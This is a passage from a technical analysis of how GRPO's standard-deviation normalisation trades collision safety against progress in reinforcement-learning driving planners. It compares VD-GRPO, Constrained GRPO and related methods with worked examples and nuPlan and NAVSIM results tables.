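Suppose each group has four plans of sixteen steps, and the trainer computes $\sigma$ over all 64 rewards. In one group, every reward is 1 except for a one-step collision. In another, one plan makes 10% less progress and earns 0.99 at every step, while the other three earn 1. At the first step, the colliding plan's advantage is −6.0 and the slow plan's is −27.7, so dividing by $\sigma$ penalises slow progress more than a collision. This may be why Tang and colleagues found that safe groups often had larger advantages than unsafe ones, which equal weighting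 alone would not explain.

(The appendix writes the mean and standard deviation as averages over the steps of a single plan. The first decision's advantage would then always be zero, so this is probably a slip in the notation.)

### A fixed divisor

Their replacement, Variance-Decoupled GRPO (VD-GRPO), subtracts the group mean and divides by a constant:

$$\tilde R_t = \frac{R_t-\mu}{c}, \qquad c = 0.1.$$

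This is the mean-only advantage of Dr. GRPO multiplied by ten. In the sixteen-step example, the first-step advantages become −7.5 for the colliding plan and −1.2 for the slow one, so the colliding plan again gets the larger penalty.

The table gives results on randomly chosen nuPlan scenarios. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For the overall score shown here, other vehicles replay their recorded movements.

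| Training | Overall | No collision | Time to collision | On drivable area | Speed | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.61 | 94.83 | 90.04 | 94.64 | 96.57 | 99.62 | 91.64 |
| GRPO | 88.65 | 93.87 | 91.57 | 96.93 | 99.65 | 99.62 | 94.11 |
| VD-GRPO | 91.23 | 97.32 | 95.02 | 97.32 | 99.45 | 99.62 | 91.94 |

GRPO improved the overall score but slightly worsened collision avoidance. VD-GRPO scored 3.45 points higher than GRPO on collision avoidance and 2.17 points lower on progress. Its overall score was also higher when the other vehicles reacted to the planner (90.04 against 88.35).

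Comfort was the same in all three versions, so the experiment does not show that GRPO traded safety for comfort. The trade-off is more likely between safety and progress. When Tang and colleagues removed the progress term from VD-GRPO's reward, the collision score rose slightly to 97.70, but the progress score fell to 68.95 because the planner became too cautious. Caution doesn't explain all of VD-GRPO's gain, though, since VD-GRPO made about as much progress as the imitation model and had fewer collisions.

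The paper's account explains the drivable-area scores less well. Leaving the road also sets the reward to zero, yet GRPO achieved most of VD-GRPO's improvement in these scores. The division evidently did not always prevent the planner from learning about severe penalties.

The collision differences also rest on few scenarios. The scores are consistent with a test of 261 scenarios, in which a single failure gives a score of 99.62. If so, GRPO scores lower than the imitation model by the equivalent of two or three scenarios, and VD-GRPO scores higher than GRPO by about nine. Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

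### What else the divisor changed

The paper lists one group size, learning rate and KL coefficient for this training, so the divisor appears to be the only setting that differs between the two runs. The divisor also changes the effective KL coefficient, which is $0.1\sigma$ under GRPO and 0.01 in every group under VD-GRPO. In a safe group with a spread of 0.02, the penalty is therefore five times as strong under VD-GRPO, which holds the planner closer to human driving. This could be one reason VD-GRPO's progress score barely moved.

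A sweep over $c$ suggests that the KL penalty is not the main cause of the safety gain. Performance was stable for values from 0.0001 to 0.1, although varying $c$ over this range changes the balance between reward and penalty a thousandfold. Tang and colleagues report that too small a KL coefficient harms the planner. The two findings are hard to reconcile if the optimiser was Adam, because lowering $c$ would then have nearly the same effect as lowering the coefficient.

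Batch scaling would have been a useful third option in this comparison.

### When a few groups dominate

Mean-only advantages preserve the size of the penalties, but this lets a rare collision dominate an update. Suppose a batch contains one group with a 10-point collision and 99 groups with a 0.1-point discomfort. The collision group supplies 99% of the squared advantages, so its four plans determine nearly the whole update. If the next batch contains no collision, its gradient will be far smaller. Adam adapts too slowly to even out such jumps, so a rare collision can cause an unusually large step.

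Without the division, large penalties can also leave smaller rewards with little effect on training. Similarly, the correctness reward seems to have overwhelmed the format reward in the tool-calling experiments in *GDPO*.

Plan-R1 limits this risk mainly through its reward. Because a collision can only reduce a step's reward to zero, no group's standard deviation can exceed 0.5. With a penalty of 1 for a one-step collision and 0.2 for an uncomfortable step, the collision group in the batch of 100 would contribute about 20% of the squared advantages instead of 99%. The KL penalty also limits the update. Tang and colleagues warn that a very small $c$ amplifies gradient noise, but they report no instability at the value they used.

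Other driving rewards penalise collisions much more heavily. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalises a collision at speed $v$ by $1000(v^2+0.5)$ points and each deceleration by 0.1. At the top speed of 6 metres per second, the collision penalty is 36,500 points. The paper's planner learns to predict future rewards. Because these predictions change so sharply near collisions, the method learns collision risk separately from efficiency and smoothness. A policy gradient with mean-only advantages would face a similar problem.

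Making the penalty smaller is not always a good answer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates, for various published reward functions, the crash rate above which staying parked would earn more reward than driving. Even under the most risk-averse function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States and still earn more reward than a parked car. A heavy penalty early in training can teach a car not to move, so the paper argues that the effective weight of collisions should generally rise as driving improves. Under group normalisation, raising that weight has no effect in groups where plans differ only in whether they collide.

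### Keeping the division and adding weights

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a similar problem on another driving benchmark but solved it while keeping the division. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on NAVSIM-v2, where a collision or leaving the road again sets the whole score to zero. Their method, Constrained GRPO, normalises each component separately, then multiplies it by a learned weight. A safety term's weight rises whenever plans break its rule more than 1% of the time.

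Applying the weights after normalisation restores the difference between groups. With weights of 0.8 for collisions and 0.1 for the ordinary driving score, if one plan in four collides, the collision contributes −1.39 to that plan's advantage, while a fault in ordinary driving by one plan in four contributes −0.17.

These are the results on real scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall |
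|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, multiplied score | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| PPO, multiplied score | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.862 | 0.589 |
| Per-component normalisation, equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Learned weights, summed reward normalised | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Learned weights, per-component normalisation | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
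| PPO with learned weights | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

As in Plan-R1, GRPO made more progress and caused more collisions. PPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, had a smaller drop in its collision score but a lower overall score than GRPO. Girgis and colleagues blame the multiplied score, which doesn't rise with improvements elsewhere once a plan breaks a safety rule.

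Learned weights restored the collision score to slightly above its starting level even when the trainer normalised the summed reward, but normalising each component separately with equal weights did not. The choice of weights seems to have mattered more for collisions than whether the trainer normalised before or after summing, though none of these runs tested advantages that only subtract the group mean.

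*OWMDrive* (2026) also keeps the division but overrides its result. Any plan that collides or leaves the drivable area gets a fixed advantage of $-\beta$. Every other plan keeps its normalised advantage if it is positive and otherwise gets zero. In the first example, the colliding plan would get $-\beta$ and the uncomfortable one zero. If all four plans collided, each would get $-\beta$, whereas GRPO and VD-GRPO could give them all zero.

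*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) combines the two ideas for control problems with a requirement at the end of a run. It adds a penalty for violations after normalisation and stops the divisor from falling below a small fraction of the typical return. This floor scales with the rewards, so it works in any units, unlike a fixed $\varepsilon$. If returns are near −100 and the fraction is 1%, the floor is about 1, so a group with a spread of 0.1 gets advantages about a tenth of their usual size.

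The test used a hybrid vehicle that had to finish a trip with its battery near a target charge. The method met the requirement in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for a version of PPO with adaptive penalties. The two algorithms differ in many other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divisor.

### When small differences matter

*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the division improved driving, but its reward has no collision term. The reward measures the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's. Each 0.1 metres of distance lowers the reward by 0.02, up to a maximum penalty of 1 at 5 metres. Small differences in this reward are exact measurements, and Yan and colleagues want the model to learn from them.

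At all-way stops, the average error was 1.866 metres with the division, 1.911 with a constant factor and 1.952 with neither, so about half of the improvement came from changing the overall scale. The car failed to stop when it should have in 5.26% of cases with the division, 5.03% with the constant factor and 5.01% with neither. The increase with the division is small, but it is in the same direction as the collision results in Plan-R1.
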